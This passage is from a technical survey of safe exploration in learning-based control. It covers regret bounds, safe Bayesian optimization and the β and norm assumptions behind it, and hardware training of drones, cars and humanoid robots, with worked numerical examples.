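Saligrama's controller calculates a margin of error that holds for all approaches at once, and bases its speed on the lowest braking value within that margin. Suppose each measurement of braking has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the allowed probability of hitting the wall at any time in 1,000 approaches is one in a million. If the estimate happens to equal the true value, the speed rises as follows:

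| Approaches completed | Margin of error (m/s²) | Braking the car relies on (m/s²) | Entry speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 24.9 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 27.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 28.0 |

Over 1,000 approaches, the differences from 28.3 m/s add up to about 650 m/s. For a car that always entered at 20 m/s, they would add up to about 8,300 m/s.

The margin of error is essential. A certainty-equivalent controller would rely on its best estimate alone, which is too high half the time, so the car would hit the wall on half of its approaches. More data would make the overshoot smaller but no less frequent. After one cautious approach, the car would have only an 18% chance of completing the next ten without a collision. Small errors in either direction do little harm when there are no constraints, but at a wall an error in one direction causes a crash.

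Saligrama proves a more general result for machines with one unknown number, where assuming a lower value is always the cautious choice. It applies under these conditions:

- The unknown number stays the same throughout.
- For every cautious value, the machine has a safe experiment that returns it to a common starting state.
- The first experiment provides some information.
- Rewards have a known limit, and the reward lost through caution shrinks to zero as the cautious value approaches the true one.

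The rate depends on how fast evidence accumulates and how much an error costs. If the total evidence grows at least as fast as t^α and the loss is at most proportional to the error raised to the power q, regret grows no faster than

T^(1 − αq/2)

apart from logarithmic factors, as long as αq is below 2. For the car, α and q are both 1, so regret is of order √(T log T). If the loss grew with the square of the error, regret would be only of order (log T)². This beats the √T rate for linear systems because the machine gets its information from normal operation and does not have to disturb itself to learn.

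These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A machine that never returns to a common state, or has several unknown parameters, may still be able to learn safely, but this theorem does not cover it. The lower bound doesn't settle such cases either, because there may be ample evidence for each pair of models but no single safe policy that can collect all of it, or the machine may have learned enough but have no safe route to the better behaviour. Saligrama leaves open the case in which the evidence grows without limit but more slowly than the length of the run.

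### Exploration supplied by the safety constraint

A safety constraint can also make learning easier. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a one-dimensional linear system much like the balancing robot. The system's expected next position must stay between two limits at every step, with high probability over the whole run. They show that enforcing these limits can provide the information that a simple feedback policy lacks.

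The balancing robot used the command u = −0.7x, and its data revealed only that a − 0.7b = 0.5. Now suppose its expected next tilt must not exceed 1 degree. At a tilt of 1 degree the usual command is fine, because it leads to an expected tilt of 0.5. At 3 degrees it would lead to 1.5, so the controller has to push harder. Say it uses a command of −2.6 instead of −2.1, and the average result is a tilt of exactly 1 degree. This gives a second equation:

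3a − 2.6b = 1

The two equations together give b = 1 and a = 1.2. The robot with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5, which looked the same under the usual policy, would have ended up at 1.25 degrees. The safety correction changes the relation between tilt and command, just as a deliberate change of gain would.

The correction has to happen often enough to be useful. Schiffer and Janson assume that the noise is large enough to push the system, in a constant fraction of steps, into the region where the limit matters. After a short opening phase, the error in a and b then shrinks like 1/√t without any added noise, and regret is of order √T. If the noise is too small for this, their method needs a longer opening phase of random pushes, lasting about T^(2/3) steps (464 in a run of 10,000), and regret is also of order T^(2/3).

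Both results require a known starting controller that keeps the expected position inside the limits with a little room to spare, which makes the random pushes safe. Schiffer and Janson acknowledge that safe learning is impossible if nobody can identify a safe controller. They also assume that the designers know the noise distribution and the length of the run.

Regret also depends on the benchmark controller. Earlier studies used the best linear controller that is safe for every possible noise value. This can be a weak benchmark, for example when one limit is much closer than the other, because a linear controller has to treat both sides alike. Schiffer and Janson allow nonlinear benchmarks. In the second part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025), they prove √T regret compared with the best truncated linear controller, which follows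 a linear rule except where the limits require a correction. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh obtain the √T rate for multidimensional systems in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*.

### Why these results do not contradict each other

When a bump or a test push tilts Schiffer and Janson's robot, feedback corrects the tilt, so the robot can repeat the experiment indefinitely. The motor, however, never recovers the margin it has used. According to Saligrama, results like Schiffer and Janson's concern systems where safe operation keeps supplying information, and the lower bound applies to systems where it does not.

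SOOPER's regret bound avoids the problem because every episode starts afresh. If the motor cooled completely between episodes, each one could provide another nat, and about 19 episodes would be enough. SOOPER's theorem also assumes that the fallback is at least as safe as the best safe policy from every state, which excludes situations where the fallback can no longer save the machine but the right bold action could. Without this assumption, SOOPER's regret against the best safe policy may grow linearly with the number of episodes.

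The evidence a controller needs before committing also depends on how safety is defined. SOOPER limits the expected cost per episode, whereas Saligrama's main examples allow a violation with a probability of only 1/T². If overheating has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, the controller is allowed up to a 5% chance of committing on a worn motor, and the evidence it needs falls from about 18 nats to 3.

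Before choosing a method, an engineer can ask whether the machine recovers after each experiment, whether a sensor measures the quantity that determines safety, and how likely a violation is allowed to be under the worst plausible model. The answers help show whether safe exploration can work at all, but not how much of it is worth doing.

### Exploring only within a cost budget

Dual-gatekeeper is a practical substitute for a general rule. It explores only after checking that a plan is safe and that its predicted extra cost fits within a budget. A preliminary version appeared in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, and Naveed and colleagues extended it in 2026. The newer version repeats these steps:

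1. Plan the mission using the best current estimate of the unknown parameters.
2. For several time horizons, create a pair of plans. One is a backup that continues the mission, and the other makes informative movements before switching to the backup.
3. Reject any pair in which either plan fails the safety check.
4. Reject any pair whose informative plan would take the total predicted cost of exploration over the budget.
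5. Carry out the informative plan with the highest score. If none remains, follow a verified backup or continue with the previous plan.
6. Use the new measurements to narrow the range of plausible parameters.

The score is

e^(−λ × duration) × predicted reduction in uncertainty

so information that arrives early counts for more. With λ = 0.1, a two-second plan that narrows the range by 0.20 scores 0.16, while a six-second plan that narrows it by 0.25 scores 0.14. The controller therefore chooses the shorter plan.

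Naveed and colleagues use two safety checks. For a drone with unknown air drag, they calculate a tube around each plan that contains the drone's path under every plausible drag value and disturbance. The informative plan's tube has to avoid obstacles and end inside the backup's tube. For a racing car with unknown friction, they simulate each plan 1,000 times with randomly drawn friction values and disturbances, then calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure.

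In the 2025 version, the user set a limit on the cost of the whole mission. For the simulated drone, the limit was 110% of the cost of a cautious plan that never learned, but the actual cost was only 82.5%, because the drone used what it learned to fly more efficiently. In a second test with two unknown drag coefficients, the cost was 81.3%. A narrow corridor ruled out many informative plans in that test, and the range for one coefficient shrank by only 34%, compared with 89% for the other.

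The 2026 version limits only the predicted extra cost of exploring. Naveed and colleagues compared it with three alternatives in three drone simulations and one racing simulation. One alternative never updated its model, one learned only from ordinary motion, and one added a weighted information term to the cost. These were the times in seconds:

| Method | Drone, course 1 | Drone, course 2 | Drone, course 3 | Racing lap |
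|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 | 244.85 |
| Learning from ordinary motion | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 | 77.10 |
| Weighted information term | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 | 77.90 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 | 76.40 |

Most of the improvement came from learning the dynamics, with or without deliberate exploration. Compared with learning from ordinary motion, Dual-gatekeeper saved 0.8 seconds on the first drone course, 0.7 seconds on the racing lap and less than 0.2 seconds on the other two courses. Ordinary flying and racing already reveal a lot about drag and friction, so deliberate exploration could add little in these tests. A better test would use a machine whose normal operation reveals less about its dynamics.

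In all four tests, the weighted method reduced uncertainty slightly more than Dual-gatekeeper but was slower. In the race, it spent 71 seconds on informative driving, compared with 10.5 for Dual-gatekeeper. Once the friction estimate was good enough, more precision did not make the car faster.

Dual-gatekeeper used very little of its budget, at most 0.81 out of 12.98 on the drone courses and 0.66 out of 8 in the race. The budget therefore acted as a safeguard and did not determine how much the machine explored. It also limits only the predicted cost, so the actual cost may be higher. Users still have to choose the budget, λ and the weight given to information when generating plans. A poor choice of λ or the weight can waste time, but it cannot get an unsafe plan past the check. The method looks for the greatest reduction in uncertainty within the budget, but Naveed and colleagues leave to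 future work how much that reduction improves later performance.

The racing version's safety check depends heavily on the allowed failure probability. In a separate simulated test, the true friction coefficient was 0.45, the lowest value the controller considered possible. With a limit of 1%, the car drove for eight seconds without a violation. With limits of 5% and 10%, the controller accepted riskier plans and the car exceeded the permitted tyre forces. The plan it chose under the 5% limit had failed in only 22 of 1,000 simulations. But the friction values in those simulations were spread evenly from 0.45 to about 0.58, and most of the failures were probably near 0.45, so a plan that is safe for 98% of plausible friction values can still be very likely to fail on the actual surface.

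The guarantee also covers only one planning step, so the chance of a failure somewhere on a lap may be much higher than the limit.

### Allowing a budget of violations

Permitting some violations also avoids the lower bound. Suppose the owner can easily notice and repair an overheated motor, and accepts one such incident. The controller can then use the full command from the start, without first gathering the 18 nats of evidence that it could never have collected safely. A worn motor overheats in the third round, and the owner repairs it and runs it gently from then on. A healthy motor keeps running and earns the full 10,000.

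Saligrama notes that the lower bound depends on safety only through the probability of committing under the dangerous model. A budget for total violation over a run need not keep this probability small, so the bound may no longer apply. Saligrama cites earlier work with Gangrade and Chen on safe linear bandits, a simpler problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action under unknown linear constraints. In that problem, a violation budget allows exploration at the edge of the safe region and makes nearly optimal learning possible.

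Some relaxed definitions of safety don't have this effect. For example, some engineers limit conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst few percent of runs. If overheating causes a loss of at least 100 and the limit is 1, the probability of committing on a worn motor can be at most 1%. The controller then needs about 4.6 nats, much less than 18 but still more than the one nat available.

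A violation budget also does not specify who is harmed by the violations. A manufacturer that tests motors in its own laboratory pays for the broken ones and profits from the better controller. A car that explores on a public road endangers other people, who may gain nothing from its improved model. Violations also tend to happen early in learning, so the first users of a new machine may bear most of the risk while later users get most of the benefit.

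An average failure rate can also hide unequal risk among owners. Suppose 1% of motors are worn and the controller runs every motor at full command. The overall failure rate is 1%, but every owner of a worn motor has a failure. Saligrama's definition of safety rules this out because it applies the same limit under every plausible model, even the unlikely ones. This strictness also prevents learning in the heat-margin example, so a budget that allows learning there has to expose the owners of worn motors to more risk.

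## Do the safety guarantees hold on real machines?

Under the guarantees in the preceding sections, the machine stays within its limits with probability at least 1 − δ, but each guarantee applies only if all its assumptions hold. Engineers have to supply some of these assumptions as numbers before learning starts, such as how fast the dynamics can change from one state to the next. Others are about the machine itself, for example that its sensors are accurate and that it doesn't wear during learning.

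### How an understated error bound causes a crash

Suppose the small car drives towards a wall at 3 m/s on an unfamiliar floor. Its model predicts that a hard stop will slow it at 6 m/s², with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m/s². The engineer counts values within 2σ of the prediction as plausible, so the lowest plausible deceleration is 5 m/s². At that rate the car stops in 3²/(2 × 5) = 0.9 metres, so the controller accepts a plan that starts braking 0.95 metres from the wall.

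But a multiple of 2 is too small for the guarantee. With B = 1, G = 3, δ = 0.05 and one state variable, the formula given earlier,

β = B + √(G + 2 ln(n/δ))

gives a multiple of 4. The lowest plausible deceleration is then 4 m/s², the car may need 1.13 metres, and the controller should reject the plan. If the floor really allows 4.4 m/s², which is inside the valid interval but outside the narrow one, the car hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s.

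The valid interval depends on B, the engineer's upper limit on the norm of the dynamics. The norm is a single number that measures how large and irregular a function is. If B should have been 3 instead of 1, the multiple is 6 and the car may need 1.5 metres. The guarantees of SOOPER and of Prajapat and colleagues both depend on this limit.

### Shortcuts in safe Bayesian optimization

The most detailed criticism of these error bounds concerns Bayesian optimization, which tunes controller settings by fitting a statistical model to past experiments and using it to choose the next one. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined SafeOpt, the best-known safe version, in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They reported that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical value of β, which sets the width of the error bounds, with a rule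 of thumb such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. The theoretical values were often so cautious that they could prevent exploration. The safety proof does not cover these substitutes, though they may work well in practice.

The team measured the effect on artificial functions with a single setting and a norm of 10. Because β includes the norm as a term, a valid β had to be above 10. On one function, SafeOpt with β = 2 tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With the proper formula for β and δ = 1%, it tried none in any run. But with a norm of 2.5 instead of 10 in the formula, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although a valid guarantee would allow only about 100.

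The team then compared the methods on 100 functions, with 10,000 runs of 20 experiments on each. Performance here is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that a method achieved:

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
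| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

With the norm set to 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was below the permitted 1%, but on the worst function it was 13%. An engineer with one machine has only one such function and doesn't know in advance how high its rate will be. Overstating the norm is safe, but at twice the true value, about two thirds of the runs never started.

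Safety also depends on the model's length scale, which describes how far apart two settings must be before their results become unrelated. When the team set it four times too high, 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function were unsafe.

### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues' own method, does not use the norm or β to decide what is safe. It needs a limit L on how steeply performance can change (a Lipschitz constant) and a limit E on the measurement error. A new setting is safe if

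measured performance − E − L × distance to the new setting ≥ threshold

Suppose a tested setting scored 8, the threshold is 5, E is 0.5 and L is 10. Any setting within 0.25 of the tested one then counts as safe. If performance can actually change twice as steeply as L allows, it may fall to 2.5 within that distance. An understated L therefore causes the same kind of failure as an understated norm.

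A limit on slope has the advantage that engineers can interpret it. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving this limit from physics or a detailed simulation, but leave engineers to judge each case. They conclude that SafeOpt-type methods cannot currently be made reliably safe in practice while they depend on a limit on the norm.

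In the tests where LoSBO did well, the team calculated L from the true test function and added 10%, which nobody can do for an unknown machine. Estimating L from experiments doesn't solve the problem, because those experiments already have to be safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores enough, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect it could fail to in unusual cases.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a limit on slope is about as hard to obtain as a limit on the norm. It also shows why performance can change very steeply close to danger. A tiny change in a controller setting can determine whether a balancing robot multiplies its tilt by 0.9999 at each step and settles, or by 1.0001 and eventually falls over.

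### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it during tuning. After each experiment, their method generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each and uses a value near the top of the range as the estimate. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two. The team then tuned two settings of a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, which balances a rod on the end of a rotating arm. All 30 experiments were safe, and the controller improved significantly.

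The theorem behind the method assumes that the true function is drawn at random from the same distribution as the generated ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced a real machine. Even if the assumption holds, the settings in their experiments guarantee only about an 89% probability of safety over a whole run.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) states that estimating the RKHS norm of an unknown function still has no general solution. A narrow spike between two measurements raises the norm without changing the data, so any finite set of measurements gives only a lower limit. The paper's method samples the function at increasingly close spacing, fits a curve to the growth of this lower limit and extrapolates to the final value. It requires noise-free measurements and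 safe access to the function. The method is therefore suitable for replacing a slow control algorithm with a fast approximation, because a computer can evaluate the original anywhere, but not for learning a robot's unknown dynamics.

Another remedy, in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), also kept a real Furuta pendulum within its safety limits during tuning.

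Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 papers that tuned controllers on hardware. They report that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimization still fix β at a value such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. They also cite a 2019 study in which wrong settings in the statistical model led to safety violations on hardware. Many later studies fixed these settings in advance, but it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown machine.

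### Uncertainty, sensors, resets and wear

Methods that use neural networks avoid calculating a norm in practice, but they need another way to measure uncertainty. SOOPER's theorem requires the true dynamics to stay within the model's error margin for every state and action, in every episode. Wendl and colleagues note that engineers can correct a model's error margins afterwards by comparing them with data. This correction depends on which states the data cover, and the machine has often avoided the states that matter most for safety. Disagreement between networks is a useful warning sign, as the tests on ANYmal D showed, but it doesn't provide the limit on the error that the theorem needs.

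The proofs also assume noise that is normally distributed or has a fixed maximum, but real errors may be small most of the time and occasionally very large, for example when a foot catches on a cable. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) shows that standard methods can violate safety limits in simulation when the noise has rare large values and varies between settings. Its proposed method remained safe in the same test and safely tuned a controller on a real Franka robot arm, though the experiments still fixed the norm at 1.

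Most of the guarantees also assume that the controller knows the machine's state, but a four-legged robot can't measure its own speed directly. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) tried adding up the readings of an acceleration sensor, but the estimate drifted from the true speed after a few seconds. Combining the readings with leg movements prevented most of the drift, but the new estimate was consistently too low because the robot had no contact sensors and the calculation assumed that all four feet were always on the ground. Cameras around a laboratory would measure the speed better, but they wouldn't help outdoors.

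For the car, a speed reading that is 10% too low makes the calculated stopping distance 19% too short, because the distance depends on the square of the speed. If readings arrive 0.05 seconds late, a car moving at 3 m/s is 15 centimetres closer to the wall than the controller calculates.

SOOPER and ActSafe also need a reset between episodes. Prajapat and colleagues point out that resets are often impossible or very costly outside the laboratory, and their method learns in one continuous run.

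Finally, the proofs assume that the dynamics stay the same. Suppose the car has learned that the friction coefficient μ is between 0.48 and 0.52, so it is allowed to travel at 4.3 m/s towards a wall two metres away. If dust then reduces μ to 0.4, a full stop takes about 2.4 metres, and the car hits the wall at 1.7 m/s. A low battery or a hot motor could weaken the brakes in the same way. Giving less weight to old measurements lets a model follow such changes, but it widens the error margins, so the machine has to keep exploring to maintain its safe set.

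### Training on hardware without a guarantee

Some teams skip formal guarantees and try to make learning so fast that the machine has little time to damage itself. Bohlinger and colleagues trained a 12 kg four-legged robot from scratch on the hardware in as little as eight minutes. They limited how far each joint could move from a standing pose. They also filtered the random exploratory movements, which otherwise shook the robot, disturbing the speed estimate and putting the hardware at risk. A person had to intervene after each fall.

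The team also compared a policy that set the leg joint angles directly with one that adjusted a built-in trot that was already stable. In simulation, the policy with the built-in trot never fell during training but reached only about 0.75 m/s, while the direct policy fell several times and reached 1.5 m/s. When the target was 0.5 m/s, both performed about equally well. The trot worked much like a known-safe policy, and it reduced performance only when the task demanded high speed.

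Two-legged robots are much less stable. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *STRIDE*, simulated the training of two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with a single robot collecting up to 83 minutes of data per run. They made the joints stiffer so that each command had a more predictable effect. They also used the robot's symmetry to turn recorded left steps into right steps and vice versa, which provided extra training data at no cost. The table gives the average time before the robot could walk and the average number of falls during training:

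| Training method | G1: minutes | G1: falls | T1: minutes | T1: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff joints and mirrored data | 13 | 443 | 13 | 437 |
| Stiff joints only | 21 | 646 | 18 | 583 |
| Mirrored data only | 22 | 689 | 66 | 2,567 |
| Neither | 49 | 1,942 | 82 | 3,250 |

With neither technique, only 4 of 7 runs on the G1 and 1 of 3 on the T1 learned to walk. The times are averages over those runs. In successful runs, 99% of the falls happened before the robot could walk, so more efficient learning prevented most of the falls without any explicit safety constraint.

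But 440 falls in 13 minutes is about one every two seconds. If a person needed a minute to stand the robot up each time, the resets alone would take more than seven hours, and every fall would add wear. The simulated acceleration sensor also had no noise or bias. Bohlinger and Peters expect errors to accumulate on a real robot, where the training reward depends on a speed calculated from this sensor.

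Another approach is to make falls less harmful. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a second robot protects a small humanoid as it learns, detects failures and resets it automatically. The system can't yet support the weight of a full-sized humanoid, and people still have to design the training programme for each task.

### Training in simulation with an emergency response

The main alternative is to do the risky learning in a simulator and give the real machine a simple emergency response. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes a policy for falling safely and getting up again that was trained on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, then run on a real Unitree G1 without further training. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a researcher pushed a real G1 as it walked on the spot, and the team switched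 it to a falling policy at the same moment. The robot braced itself and protected its critical parts. This tested the response but not the robot's ability to detect a fall, since the team knew when the push was coming.

Simulated training does not always transfer so easily. *AGILE* (2026) reports that policies for standing up worked on both a real G1 and a real T1, but a standard method for imitating a dance failed to transfer even to another simulation. It worked on the real G1 only after the team varied the simulated physics more widely and discouraged rapid changes in the commands.

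Bohlinger and colleagues argue for learning on the robot partly because a policy trained in simulation has to cover a wide range of simulated bodies, so it isn't fitted to any particular one. A policy that learns on the robot can fit that machine and adjust to wear, a low battery or new parts.

An emergency stop also relies on assumptions. Wendl and colleagues criticize an earlier safe-learning method for assuming that the machine can stop instantly in any state. A slow-moving robot arm nearly can, but the car may need 1.5 metres to stop from 3 m/s, and a humanoid that cuts power to its motors collapses. The controller then has to know how early to trigger the stop, which depends on the same unknown dynamics.

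People who favour imperfect guarantees can point out that 96% of Fiedler and colleagues' runs stayed safe even with the careless setting of β = 2, and that cautious methods have worked on real pendulums, drones and cars. Critics can reply that engineers who trust an invalid guarantee may remove other protections. Fiedler and colleagues recommend SafeOpt-type methods only where a single violation would have severe consequences. If a crash only wastes an experiment, they recommend methods that tolerate crashes, because bolder exploration can find better policies. Stenger and colleagues describe several such methods, including some that allow a fixed number of failures.

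The two approaches can also work together. SOOPER's race car began with a policy from a simulator. Tokmak and colleagues trained policies in six simulated environments and then changed the conditions, such as by adding wind to a lunar lander. Their safe method learned a constant correction to each command, tuning at most eight numbers. It improved the reward in all six environments without a violation.

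### How much a few runs can prove

Small hardware tests can reveal a bad guarantee much more easily than they can confirm a good one. If a method is supposed to be safe in 99% of runs, two violations in ten runs would be strong evidence against that claim, because the chance of two or more would be only 0.4% if it were true. But ten safe runs would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were 20%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 independent runs without a violation. With 80-minute runs, like those of the four-legged Open Ant robot, that would take about 400 hours.

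The 30 safe experiments on Tokmak and colleagues' pendulum count as one success, because the theorem covers a whole tuning run and each experiment depended on the results of the earlier ones. *STRIDE* used only two simulated runs for most of its settings. That is enough to show a difference between 440 falls and more than 2,000, but not to estimate how often training goes badly wrong.

More runs on the same machine would not show how the method performs on others. When Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2, more than a quarter of the runs on one function were unsafe, but a team that tested only an easier function could have repeated the experiment thousands of times without discovering this. Robots of the same model also differ in friction, wear and calibration, so estimating a fleet's failure rate requires testing many of them.

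None of these hardware studies tests both a flawed guarantee and simulation with an emergency response on the same machine, so they also don't show which works better. A fair comparison would give both methods the same simulator, starting policy and robot time, and count the falls, repairs and human interventions during training and after deployment. The counts after deployment matter because a policy trained in simulation may avoid every fall during training but fail on a floor that the simulator did not include.
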